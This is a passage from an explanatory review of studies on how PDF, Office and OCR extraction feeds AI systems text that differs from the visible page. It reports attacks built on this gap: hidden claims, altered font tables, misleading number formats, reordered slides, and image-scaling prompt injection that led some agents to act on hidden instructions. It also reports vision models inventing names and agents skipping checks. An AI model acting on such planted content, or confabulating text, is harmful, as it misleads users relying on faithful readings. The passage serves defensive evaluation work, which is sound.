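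Liu and Ming viewed every page in ten PDF programs and kept it only if the planted claim was invisible in all of them. As a control, they removed the gap from each document, left the visible story and the request unchanged, and ran the 36 combinations five times on each of seven services. None of these 1,260 runs produced the planted claim or answer, so the models were not arriving at "LARK-27XQ9" by chance. The researchers did not count a summary as a success if it only warned that the file contained hidden text.

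### Results for extractors and services

All 16 PDF programs and conversion tools that Liu and Ming tested had at least some of the gaps. Ten of them can both display a page and extract its text, so the text each one extracted could be compared directly with what it displayed. PDFium, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, extracted something different from what it displayed for 22 of the 25 test files. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, with 9.

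Acrobat's low score doesn't mean that the other 16 files came through intact. Acrobat failed to export text from several of the font-decoding files, and Liu and Ming treat missing text and errors as failures of availability, not as mismatches, although missing text can also be a completeness failure.

The six tools that only prepare text for other software had between 10 gaps (LlamaParse, which is designed for use with language models) and 20 (PyPDF, a common Python library). All six returned the false characters from the altered ToUnicode table. None returned the false ActualText, but only because they ignore ActualText. They would therefore also lose legitimate replacement text, and adding support for this accessibility feature would expose them to the attack.

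In March 2026, Liu and Ming sent Corpus B to the APIs of seven commercial services. Every service had at least 12 gaps. Gemini 3 had the fewest and GPT-5.4 the most, with 21, including all of the semantic-override and hidden-text gaps. Alibaba's Qwen-Long service had all three reading-order gaps, while GPT-5.4 had only one. This suggests that Qwen-Long's extractor follows the order of the drawing commands.

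The counting rule is generous to the attacker. A service has a gap if at least one of ten separate calls produces the planted content, in either kind of task. A few lucky successes could have inflated the totals under such a rule, but the repeated calls show that this seldom happened. Of the 169 combinations of gap, task and service with any success, 161 succeeded in at least eight calls out of ten. Most of the others in the full set never succeeded at all. This is what one would expect if a fixed piece of software either passes the altered text to the model or drops it. (Ten calls are still too few for a precise rate. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.)

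GPT-5.4's score of 21 out of 25 is the number of known gaps an attacker could choose from. It does not mean that GPT-5.4 would misread 84% of PDFs, because each gap counts once, however rare it is in practice, and Liu and Ming built every test file to contain one. An attacker needs only one gap that works, so a service with 12 gaps is not necessarily much safer than one with 21.

Liu and Ming reported the findings to all seven vendors before submitting the paper. Newer models have since replaced many of those they tested, and the vendors may also have changed their extractors.

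### The same model by different routes

Liu and Ming also sent the documents to some of the same models by other routes. The table gives the number of gaps, out of 25, that they found on each.

| Model | Provider's API | Web chat | Cloud host |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
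| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | not tested |

Neither the API nor the web chat is consistently safer. Claude had four more gaps in the web chat than through the API, while Gemini had none in the web chat, though only on short documents. Kimi and Qwen each had 17 gaps through the API and 13 or 14 in the web chat. Qwen's chat used a different model, however, so the route alone may not explain its difference.

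GPT-5.4 had four fewer gaps through Azure than directly from OpenAI. Off-page text, nearly zero-size text, zero-height text and one of the reading-order errors no longer reached the answer. The semantic overrides and most of the font-decoding gaps remained. Using Claude through Amazon Bedrock did not change its total. A company should therefore test a model through the provider it intends to use.

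Running a model on the user's own computer improves privacy but does not solve the problem either, because the text of an attached PDF still depends on the extractor included in the local program. In two such programs, Ollama and LM Studio, planted or corrupted text reached the model's input for 16 and 17 of the 25 gaps, respectively. LM Studio also timed out on three files. For these programs, Liu and Ming examined the model's input rather than its answer, so the totals are not strictly comparable with those in the table.

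Changing the model while keeping the provider often had less effect than changing the route. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, three Anthropic models of very different ability, had exactly the same 15 gaps through the API. The obvious explanation is that all three received the same extracted text. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 both had 21, and GPT-5.5 had 18. The three that disappeared were the off-page, near-zero-size and zero-height text that Azure had also removed, which looks more like a new filter than better reasoning. (Since each extractor has its own pattern of errors, an auditor can also use test files like these to infer which kind of extractor a service uses.)

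The routes also change over time. When Jin and colleagues tested chat products in 2025, ChatGPT and Claude could read white text and zero-size text in a PDF, but DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok could not. By the time Liu and Ming ran their tests, Grok's web chat had 18 gaps. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different files, but it suggests that an old test of a chat product is weak evidence about the current version.

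A more capable model can still help if it has tools to inspect the page and a reason to use them. *Noroboto* (2026), a set of tests by the legal software maker Tritium, shows how important that reason is. When an altered font turned the whole text of a contract into meaningless symbols, the strongest models noticed. Working as agents, they converted the document to page images and used character recognition to recover the words.

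They did much worse when the stored text made sense. Tritium prepared an agreement whose page named Maryland as the governing law while the stored text named Delaware. The two names have the same number of letters, but a single altered font is not enough because the *e* in "Delaware" has to appear once as an *a* and once as a *d*. Every platform reported Delaware from the Word version, and most did so from the PDF. Tritium suspects that agents use the stored text when it is readable because rendering a page and reading the image costs more.

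Tritium does not give the number of trials, and it was developing a font check for its own software, so its results are closer to a demonstration than a measurement. They do fit Liu and Ming's finding that models usually treat extracted text as ordinary evidence. An agent has little reason to check the page when the extracted text says "Delaware", a normal choice of law for an American contract, but meaningless symbols would give it one.

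## Office files: stored values, hidden parts and reading order

An extractor can misread a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file even when no font has been altered. Excel routinely stores one number and displays another, and PowerPoint doesn't record the order in which people should read the text on a slide. To return what a person would see, an extractor has to repeat much of the Office program's work, and most extractors do only some of it.

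### A package of linked parts

Files ending in .docx, .xlsx and .pptx use Office Open XML, Microsoft Office's default format since 2007. Each file is a container, called a *package*, that holds byte streams called *parts* (Ecma International, 2008). In a spreadsheet, one part holds a sheet's cells and another holds the formats that control how numbers look, so Excel may need both to display a cell. Relationship files record how the parts refer to one another.

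Any extraction involves three decisions, which Li calls *selection* (which parts to read), *interpretation* (whether to apply display rules) and *serialization* (the order of the output). An extractor can get any of these wrong and still return fluent text with no error message.

### Stored and displayed numbers

Cell B9 in Li's example budget stores the total, 1,000,000. Excel displays it as $1,000 because the cell's number format contains a trailing comma, which tells Excel to divide the number by a thousand for display. This is an ordinary feature, and Microsoft's *Number format codes in Excel for Mac* includes an example in which 12000 appears as 12. A manager who opens the budget could approve $1,000. The extractor markitdown ignores the format and returns 1,000,000, so an AI system that summarises the same file reports a budget a thousand times larger.

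A programmer who compared the extracted number with the cell would conclude that the extraction was perfect, because 1,000,000 is what the cell contains.

Accountants use such formats to show figures in thousands, usually under a heading that states the unit. A person who sees 1,000 under "$ thousands" correctly reads it as a million dollars. A model that receives the same heading with the stored value, 1,000,000, might report a billion. The stored value is correct, but the extractor has dropped the display format that made the heading correct.

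*FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about financial spreadsheets, converts each workbook to text before the model reads it. A cell that displays $1.2M becomes 1200000.0, which is the same amount, but the converted text also includes every hidden row and column. The paper lists the conversion as a central limitation because its scores measure how well models read the converted text and may not apply to the original Excel files.

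Formulas create another pair of numbers. A cell can hold a formula together with the result of the last calculation. Excel can recalculate when someone opens the file, but an extractor with no calculation engine returns the saved result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, give an example in which Excel displays 57,299 and the saved result is 92,874. All eight spreadsheet extractors in their tests returned the saved result. (The team includes both Liu and Ming, who ran the PDF tests.)

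### Missing and hidden text

Li's second example is a pump manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Word stores the footer in a separate part of the file, so an extractor that reads only the main text misses the limit. If someone then asks for the maximum pressure, the model can only answer that the manual does not give one.

Hidden text causes the opposite error. In a compliance report, Li formatted one sentence as hidden, so Word doesn't show it by default. The sentence claims that the company has a SOC 2 Type II certification, the result of an outside audit of its security controls. Markitdown and python-docx return it as ordinary text, with nothing obvious to distinguish it from the visible sentences when a model processes the report.

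The hidden text can be as short as two letters. Another of Li's reports describes a data transfer as "authorized", with a hidden "un" immediately before the word. Microsoft Word often splits a word into fragments during editing, so an extractor has to join neighbouring fragments to avoid producing broken words from ordinary documents. If it also includes the hidden fragment, the model receives "unauthorized". That is a normal English word and the sentence still makes sense, so a filter that examines only the extracted text has nothing to flag.

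### Reading order on a slide

A contract slide in Li's tests reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", with each word in its own text box. To indemnify someone is to agree to cover their losses, so swapping the two names changes who pays. PowerPoint stores each box's position and the order in which to draw the boxes, which may differ from the reading order. Some extractors follow the drawing order. Others sort the boxes by their exact vertical position, so a difference far smaller than a pixel can put the last word first. Li arranged the boxes so that both methods produce "Client indemnifies Contractor".

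The extracted text has the same three words as the slide, so a check for added or missing words would pass it.

Li also tested the five PowerPoint extractors on a plain grid of four boxes, which a person reads as A, B, C, D. Only IBM's Docling returned them in that order. Two of the others returned C, A, D, B and two returned B, A, D, C.

### What ten extractors return

To find out how widespread these errors are, Li studied ten extractors popular in AI software. Li first analysed the source code of the underlying libraries to see where in a file they could read text. Li then put a unique string in each of many such places, ran the extractors and searched their output for the strings. This second step was necessary because an extractor may read text and then discard it.

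In 31 places, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of these, some extractor returned text that a person does not see, such as speaker notes and hidden rows. In the other 12, some extractor dropped visible text, such as footnotes and text boxes. Ten of the 19 additions were in PowerPoint files, and 8 of the 12 omissions were in Word files. Every extractor had at least one error of either kind.

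Extractors that read more text omit less but tend to return more hidden material. Apache Tika, which handles all three formats, dropped visible text in only one tested place, in Word, but returned invisible text from 15. Python-docx, which handles only Word, dropped visible text in six places and returned invisible text from one. The safer choice depends on the use, since a company that reviews pump manuals probably fears omissions more, while one that vets suppliers probably fears false claims more.

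Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in a separate test of 13 tools. Working from the format's specification, they confirmed 21 ways to make an extractor return something different from what Office displays. In 17 of the 21 cases, Markitdown returned the content that Office did not display. A software update can also change the result. Version 3.8.3 of the converter pandoc ignored a text box beyond the edge of the page, but version 3.10 returned it. A company that upgrades an extractor to recover more text could therefore introduce a new error.

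The extractors handled display rules less well than selection. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors in Li's study returned 1,000,000 for a cell that displays $1,000. Only Tika applied the number format, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it too returned the stored number when the format replaced that number with fixed text.

Many AI products use the same few extractors. Liu and colleagues traced the default Office readers of 16 popular open-source projects and found markitdown in four of them, including Microsoft's AutoGen and GraphRAG. Six others read spreadsheets through a general data library that relies on openpyxl by default. In the 12 Excel cases, openpyxl returned the unseen content 10 times.

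### Losses in ordinary files

Li looked for these features in 2,229 real files from a government document collection and national open-data portals. Among presentations, 71% had speaker notes. Among Word documents, 56% had a footer, 24% a header, 13% a footnote and 7% hidden text. Among spreadsheets, 7% had a number format that made a displayed value materially different from the stored one, and 6% had a hidden sheet. These features can cause errors but don't always do so. A footer that gives only the document's title, for example, would rarely change an answer.

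Liu and colleagues found some of the same features less often than Li did. In public samples of 2,000 spreadsheets and 2,000 Word files, fewer than 2% had hidden sheets or hidden text. They searched for a narrower set of number-format tricks, which may explain that difference, but the results for hidden sheets probably differ because the two teams sampled different kinds of files. The disagreement matters for screening uploads, because a warning about every hidden sheet might be tolerable if it appeared on 2% of files but tiresome at 6%. A warning about every set of speaker notes would be useless.

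The losses also show up when people ask ordinary questions about Office files. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, tested three web chat products in April and May 2026. On questions about Word files, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.5%, GPT-5.5 Thinking 68.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.3%. Human annotators, who made a single pass through the files, scored 78.6%. GPT-5.5 scored only 17% on questions about headers and 6% on questions about hyperlinks, yet it came first on the benchmark's separate set of expert-level questions. Since it could do the harder analysis, it probably failed the simpler questions because it had not received the headers or hyperlinks.

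Text colour and highlighting can carry meaning too. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, examined 6,462 Word policy documents and found deliberate red text or highlighting in 32.8% of them. In 10.3%, the marking was on a sentence that states an obligation. They then asked a model to list the requirements that each document's author had marked, using up to 79 documents in each run. They scored the lists from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and wrongly included requirements. The model scored 0.69 with a converter that preserves the markings and labels their likely meaning, 0.15 with Docling, and 0.075 with plain text.

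Zhao and colleagues call the result confident error, because the model guessed when it could not see the colours. That description fits Docling, whose text led the model to list 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, against 1.1% with their own converter. It does not fit plain text, where the model listed only 0.5% of the unmarked requirements and mostly left requirements out. The test asks directly about the markings, so the scores exaggerate how much colour matters to a typical question. Still, most converters discard colour that a person would see at a glance.

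Zhao and colleagues' own converter initially missed headers, footers, footnotes and tracked changes. Although they had set out to study this kind of loss, they discovered it only when they ran the converter on an outside benchmark.

### Five attacks on eight products

Anthropic's and OpenAI's help pages give few details about how their chat products extract Office files. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* states that Claude extracts only text from documents other than PDFs. OpenAI lists Word, Excel and PowerPoint files among the formats ChatGPT accepts, but describes reading text and images together only for PDFs. Li therefore treated each product as a black box and tested its output.

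In October 2026, Li tested four chat assistants and four coding agents with five kinds of attack: a hidden claim, a footer that extractors miss, a misleading number format, a reversed slide and a hidden prefix. Li ran each attack ten times on each product, for a total of 400 trials. An attack succeeded if the answer used the wrong reading and did not mention any discrepancy. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

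| Product | Number format | Hidden claim | Hidden prefix | Missed footer | Slide order | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Chat assistants* | | | | | | |
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Claude | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 80% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40% |
| *Coding agents* | | | | | | |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 86% |
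| Codex | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 82% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24% |
| Antigravity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 22% |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the trials, and every product failed all ten trials of at least one attack. The number-format attack was the most effective, succeeding in 70 of 80 trials.

Chat assistants gave the wrong reading in 75% of their trials and coding agents in 54%, but the agents worked in two different ways. Copilot CLI and Codex mostly relied on the text that a standard conversion returns. Claude Code and Google's Antigravity unpacked the file and looked at its parts, but both still made errors. Claude Code found the footer every time but never applied the number format, while Antigravity usually applied the number format but never read the footer.

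Products from the same company could behave very differently. Anthropic's and Google's coding agents did much better than their chat assistants, but OpenAI's Codex did much worse than ChatGPT.

The comparison between chat assistants and agents is not exact, because Li gave them different requests. The chat assistants got "Summarize this file", while the agents got specific tasks, such as finding the total due on an invoice. A summary can leave out a pressure limit that the model did receive, so some of the missed-footer successes may reflect poor editing. (Neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft 365 Copilot made that error in ten attempts.)

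Li used only a few files for each attack, partly because every file had to be uploaded to the chat assistants through a browser. Ten trials with the same file show whether a product repeats an error, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle other files. The percentages also weight each attack equally, so they do not estimate how often people get wrong answers in daily use. A vendor can also change its extractor without notice, which could make any row of the table out of date.

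Liu and colleagues' larger experiment makes it less likely that Li's results depend on a few unusual files. They built ten realistic financial documents for each of their 21 constructions and ran 8,400 trials on four APIs. The unseen content appeared in the answer as fact in 48% to 76% of trials, depending on the API. It never appeared in 840 trials with clean copies of the documents. In seven web chatbots, each construction either worked in all ten documents or failed in all ten, which again suggests that fixed extraction software is responsible.

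### Whether a better model would notice

A more capable model can notice and correct these errors only if three conditions hold. The extracted text has to contain a clue that something is wrong. The model has to treat the clue as evidence of faulty extraction rather than as an odd fact about the document. It also needs a way to check the original file, and has to use it.

Often the extracted text contains no clue that anything was lost. If an extractor returns the same text for the budget that displays $1,000 and for another that displays $1,000,000, a model that has only the text cannot determine which file it came from. Any single total it reports will be wrong for one of the two files, however well it reasons.

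Li tested this by giving text extracted with markitdown directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. The test covered four of the attacks and left out the slide, because its word order depends on the extractor. Each model answered a neutral question about each file ten times. All 120 answers followed the wrong reading. With text from clean versions of the same files, all 120 answers were right. Only the extracted text differed, so it must have caused the errors.

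None of the models flagged the thousandfold increase in the total. Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual line items, as a careful reader would. But the extractor had ignored the number format of the line items too, so the inflated items added up to the inflated total, and the check made the wrong answer look better supported. In a further test with 28 new attack files, all 84 answers from the same three models were wrong.

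This experiment was a hard test of the argument because the models were recent and capable and the questions were easy. But it was also an unfair test, because the prompt limited the models to the extracted text, so they could not open the file or look at the page. For the pump manual, the prompt also required the reply "not stated" if the text gave no limit, and that was the correct reply to the text they had. The results show that a strong model cannot repair bad extraction from the text alone, but not what it would do with access to the file.

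Comparisons within actual products support the same conclusion. Claude's app reads Office files with a published set of tools, so Liu and colleagues could compare several models that share one ingestion path. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 differ greatly in ability, but all three repeated the unseen content from the same 16 of the 21 constructions. On OpenAI's API, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 produced the same outcome for every construction.

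Even when a model detects that something is wrong, it does not always act on it. In Howard's algebra quiz, both assistants reported that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page but solved it anyway.

The best evidence for the argument comes from agents that can inspect the original file. When Antigravity examined the budget file, it reported that the cell displays 1,000 but stores 1,000,000, which tells the user what went wrong. Li attributes this to how thoroughly Antigravity inspected the file, and notes that it resisted the attacks about as well as Claude Code with a smaller model. An agent that skipped the relevant step gave the wrong answer, even if it was thorough elsewhere.

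Li's test of Notion, an application for writing and organising documents, suggests that the choice of model can matter. Notion lets users pick the model behind its assistant, and Li ran the five attacks with four of them. All four began with extracted text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from that text alone and gave the wrong reading in all 50 trials each. Grok-4.6-xhigh also had a vision model read the rendered document, and it resisted every attack. GLM-5.3-max took that extra step only for the pump manual, where it got the pressure limit right every time. It failed all 40 of its other trials.

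A better model can therefore help if it looks at the page more often. But GLM had the same tool when it read the budget and did not use it, presumably because 1,000,000 is a plausible budget. A developer can make the comparison automatic so that it doesn't depend on the model deciding to check. This can be done with page images or with a program such as Li's Prism, which reconstructs the visible text from the file's display rules.

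## Words changed by character recognition and vision models

Page images avoid many extraction errors, but only if the program that reads them returns what is on the page. If the workshop has only a paper copy of the valve agreement and scans it, the AI system has to recognise every word and price from the shapes of the characters.

Readers can notice a recognition error when it produces garbled text. In *FinCriticalED*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested 13 systems on financial documents and found recurring errors such as "transfessor" for "transferor", which a spelling checker would flag. Replacing one digit or real word with another doesn't produce garbled text, because the result is still a valid number or word. Two programs with similar overall accuracy can therefore differ a lot in how easy their errors are to detect, as *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) found with eighteenth-century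 print.

### Misread shapes

Classical optical character recognition (OCR) finds the text on a page and matches each shape to a character. Most of its errors come from misreading shapes, such as reading a faint 8 as a 6 or missing an accent.

Misread digits still defeat current AI agents. Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *TreasuryQA Bench*, wrote 70 questions about an archive of 1,435 scanned US Treasury publications, each with a single number as its answer. Ten agents could search the archive and send pages to a commercial reading service. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts. Misread digits were the most common cause of failure, at 36%, and affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. (The reading service may itself use a language model, but the usual confusion, of an 8 with a 6 or a 9, looks like a problem of shape.)

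One question asked for the states' combined balance in the unemployment trust fund in June 1945. The answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 is faint, and in 16 of 30 attempts the agent read it as a 6. The agent could have checked the digit against the rest of the table, where receipts minus withdrawals equal the correct balance.

Such errors also occur on clean pages. Examples in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) include a museum's conversion rate that changed from 26% to 20% and an extra digit that made a software timeout ten times longer.

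### The Xerox fault

In July 2013, a Xerox scanner produced a copy of a construction plan with the wrong room sizes. The copy gave the area of one room as about 22 square metres and that of a much larger room next to it as 14. David Kriesel investigated the fault and described it in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. Character recognition was off, so the machine should only have captured an image of the page, but it also changed a 65 to an 85 in a cost table. The false 8 was crisp and had the dent on its left side that distinguishes an 8 from a 6.

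The cause was compression. To save space, the scanner cut the page image into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, and stored one patch per group, which it used in place of the others. When the matching was too loose, the scanner grouped a 6 with 8s and reproduced it as an 8. JBIG2, the image format involved, also has a lossless method, which stores the difference between each original patch and its substitute. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left this correction out.

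Xerox's support staff were as surprised as Kriesel was. On August 6, a vice-president told him that the company knew characters could change at the compression setting called "normal", and Xerox recommended a higher one. Three days later, Kriesel reproduced the fault at the higher setting. Xerox then confirmed an eight-year-old software bug in a range of machines numbering in the hundreds of thousands, and released the first patches on August 22. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archival use.

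The Xerox fault is harder to catch than an extraction error because the page a person sees is wrong too. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page would show no difference. People noticed only because the numbers made no sense. The larger room was labeled with the smaller area, and the costs in the table were out of order when they should have been ascending.

### Probable words in place of printed ones

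Many newer systems read pages with a vision-language model, which generates text piece by piece. Each piece depends on the image, the words so far, and patterns the model learned from its training text. If the printed word is unlikely, those patterns can outweigh the image.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, measured this dependence with pages of random letters, where the learned patterns don't help. DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell from 88% on ordinary text to 20% in the mode that compresses the page most, and from 98% to 62% in a less compressed mode. PaddleOCR-v5, a classical system, lost only about 5 points. When the researchers replaced ordinary words with absurd ones, DeepSeek-OCR turned "Squeaker" into "Square" and "rebound" into "rebroadcast".

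*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to real documents than random letters are. Fifteen systems transcribed 1,455 pages on which about 5% of the characters had been altered, so that "standard" might become "sdanartd", while the print stayed fully legible. The specialised vision model olmOCR copied about 95% of the scrambled words correctly, but 59% of its errors on scrambled English words came from restoring the original word. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share was 24%. The classical programs Tesseract and docTR never restored a word. Gemini 3 Flash didn't either, so vision models do not have to behave this way.

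The scrambled words also caused errors in nearby untouched words, raising Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those words from 0.4% to 2.9%.

Lee and colleagues then examined the internal workings of Qwen3-VL-4B and found that it gave more attention to a scrambled word than to the normal one, so it had not overlooked the odd spellings. It restored the usual spelling only when its internal representation of the scrambled word stayed close to that of the original. This happened with 8% to 10% of words of four to six letters and with none of eight or more.

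Models can also misread strings that have no likely correction. In an account number, for example, a language model has few clues about which digit comes next. On 150 real compliance documents, models that read the page directly had a median score of 69 out of 100 for finding ten-character product codes, while systems that transcribed the page first and then analysed the text had a median of 93.5. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports repeated sequences, miscounted zeros and swapped digits in long numbers.

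Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found more serious changes in 175 pages of typewritten documents from Uruguay's military dictatorship. Vision models did best by the usual measure. Qwen 3.6 got 1.7% of the characters wrong on the median page, against 5.7% for docTR, the best classical program. But the vision models also swapped one person's name for another, changed the names of countries, and added people to lists of names. Most of the swaps were where the print was clearly legible. Where the page was unreadable, the models tended to invent words, despite instructions to mark such places as illegible.

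Investigators use this archive to document human rights abuses, so one invented name could do more harm than a page of misspellings. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but no counts, so it is unclear how common they are.

### The DAISY study

In *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, the DAISY Consortium, which promotes accessible publishing, tested whether a vision model could be trusted to convert long PDFs for people who use braille or screen readers. The test used one document, the 317-page final report of a Canadian inquiry into a mass shooting. The two million words in the title are presumably the total over repeated conversions, since each comparison covers about 70,000 words.

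The researchers compared 1,404 passages of Gemini Flash 3.5's transcription with the text that Adobe Acrobat exported from the PDF, and 3.34% of the words differed. Most of the differences came from faults in the PDF's own text layer. A faulty character table, for example, turned "COVID" into "COvID", an accidental case of the ToUnicode mismatch that Liu and Ming studied. The researchers checked the remaining differences against the visible page and found that Gemini had introduced only four, or about one in 17,500 words. It had corrected "theme" to "them" and "came" to "come", altered the spelling of a Mi'kmaw name, and changed the surname Mae to Mac.

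The researchers then told Gemini to transcribe character for character and ran it five more times. They also tested other tools:

| Tool | Runs | Confirmed changes to the text |
|---|---:|---|
| Gemini, original prompt | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini, verbatim prompt | 5 | 0 to 2 per run |
| Marker | 7 | The same 7 in every run, plus some misread letters |
| Mistral OCR | 5 | "Portapique" became "Portuguese" 3 to 5 times per run, plus a few others |
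| Equalify Reflow | 5 | "Theme" became "them" in every run, plus 0 to 3 other rewordings |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 5 | 8 to 12 per run |
| ABBYY FineReader | 2 | 7 with English only, 1 with French added |

ABBYY FineReader, the only classical OCR program in the study, did not reword anything. It lost accents, but most came back when the researchers switched on French. The systems with language models made changes that are harder to see. Marker changed "denturist", a person who makes dentures, to "dentist" in all seven runs. Equalify Reflow changed Highway 4 to Highway 2 in one run. In another, it wrote that a woman had been "hearing" about the shootings that began in Portapique, when the document said "reading".

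The verbatim prompt helped, but it isn't a complete fix. Lee and colleagues tried a similar instruction on two small models. It removed roughly 30% to 50% of the extra errors on altered pages but slightly increased errors on clean ones.

Gemini's result is impressive, but the DAISY researchers left out tables and any paragraph under 100 characters. The error rate they measured therefore describes running prose from one document, and is weak evidence of how accurately Gemini would read a price list.

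### One wrong digit in 500

A low error rate can still be serious in a table, because the user may need every digit to be right. If a program misreads each digit with probability p, the chance of at least one error among n digits is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*TableVision* (Zhou and Snyder, 2026) tested several OCR programs on cleanly printed tables of election returns. The best open-source program, docTR, reproduced 99.0% of the digits correctly. At that rate, the chance that a 500-digit table contains at least one wrong digit is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the average table of that size would contain five. With an error rate of 0.1%, roughly what Lee and colleagues measured for Tesseract across all characters on clean English pages, the chance is still 39%. To bring it below 1%, a program could misread no more than about one digit in 50,000.

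The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every digit is equally likely to be wrong. Real errors often cluster, such as where the scan is blurred. At the same average rate, clustering leaves more tables with no errors and more errors in the rest, so 99.3% is probably somewhat too high. The assumptions may still be roughly right. In Zhou and Snyder's Wisconsin election data, the share of columns that failed a check rose with column length much as this formula predicts, at 1.1 defects per 1,000 cells in general elections.

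A second reading of the same page is far from an independent check. In Tambi and colleagues' tests, 62% of the wrong numbers came from more than one agent. At least one attempt was right on 68 of the 70 questions, but a majority vote would have answered at most 50 correctly.

Arithmetic is a better check. Zhou and Snyder accept a column without further review only if its rows add up exactly to the printed total. On three badly degraded pages from 1888, 51 columns passed, and all were correct. But this check cannot detect a whole column placed under the wrong candidate's name. Even on the clean tables, docTR put only 83.7% of the numbers in the right row and column.

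Text similarity scores hide such errors because they count every character alike. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of 1,250.00 read as 12,500.00, which changes only a few characters but makes the amount ten times larger. The paper therefore checked 9,481 individual facts on 859 financial pages. Qwen3.5-397B scored higher than Llama 4 Maverick on overlap with the correct text (98.1% against 98.0%) but preserved fewer of the facts (89.7% against 96.9%). MinerU2.5 had 95.7% overlap but got 54% of the currency symbols and units right.

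### Effects on search and answers

In a retrieval system, a recognition error can keep the search from finding the right passage, or mislead the model once the passage is found. Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, using 570 difficult business documents. They compared answers based on PaddleOCR-VL's text with answers based on a correct transcription.

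On very long or very wide pages, the search found less of the evidence, and answer accuracy fell by a similar amount, 20 to 22 points. On pages that use colour, underlining or strikethrough to carry meaning, search performance fell by about 11 points but answer accuracy fell by 41, so the model often received the right passage and still answered wrongly.

In one of their contracts, for example, someone had crossed out a 90-day delivery deadline and written 60 days. The OCR program read every character correctly but dropped the line through the old deadline, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The model failed to identify which deadline applied and attributed the conflict to a drafting error.

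The model can sometimes answer correctly despite recognition errors. On pages with watermarks, the ten OCR systems averaged 80.5% for recognition, yet 90.2% of the answers were right. The model can usually work out a few damaged words from the rest of the sentence, but there are often no such clues for a damaged price or deadline.

### Text that depends on the size of the image

A system may shrink a page image before the model reads it, which can remove small print. The footnote in the valve agreement could become unreadable this way even though it is clear on screen.

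An attacker can also use the shrinking of an image to add text. Each pixel of the reduced image combines several pixels of the original, so a pattern that blends into the background at full size can stand out when the image is small. Earlier image-scaling attacks mostly changed which object or scene a program recognised. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used the effect to hide written instructions.

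Researchers planted text in 300 images and shrank them from 512 to 64 pixels a side. On average, four commercial models reported the planted text in the small version but not in the original in 59% of cases. The rate dropped to 18% at 128 pixels and 6% at 336. A page of ordinary text would be illegible at 64 pixels, so this is a stress test rather than a likely attack on a contract. It measures what the models reported at each size, not what a person could see. When the researchers put the images on web pages, AI agents acted on the hidden instruction about 4% of the time. In a separate test, a detector that compares a model's readings at several sizes cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%.

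### Whether to correct an author's typo

The DAISY Consortium counts a corrected typo as an error, because its readers should get what the author wrote. Correcting "theme" to "them" breaks the character standard but leaves the claim intact. Whether such a correction is corruption depends on the task. It is harmless for a summary and may be useful for a search index, since a search for "valves" could then find a clause about "vlaves". It is corruption if someone wants to quote a witness, mark a student's spelling or check a contract before signing it.

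Allowing only helpful corrections requires the program to distinguish mistakes from correct words. Marker, for example, changed "denturist", which was correct.

Tambi and colleagues' benchmark takes the opposite approach to DAISY. In seven of its questions, the printed figure disagrees with the table's totals, and the answer key follows the totals. One Treasury volume gives a Census Bureau subtotal for 1979 as $50,521,194.74, but the rows add up to $50,531,194.75. The agent used the printed figure in eight of 30 attempts, and the benchmark marked those answers wrong, although an archivist would have considered the figure a faithful transcription.

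Both kinds of reader can get what they need if the transcription keeps the printed figure and the answer mentions the likely error. If the program corrects the figure during transcription, the model that writes the answer may never receive the printed one.

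## Files that arrive cut short, in pieces or not at all

An AI system can read every word it receives correctly and still mislead, as with the dropped footnote, because part of the document never reached it. Someone has to read the original to notice what is missing, but people often ask for a summary to avoid reading it.

### Failed uploads and length limits

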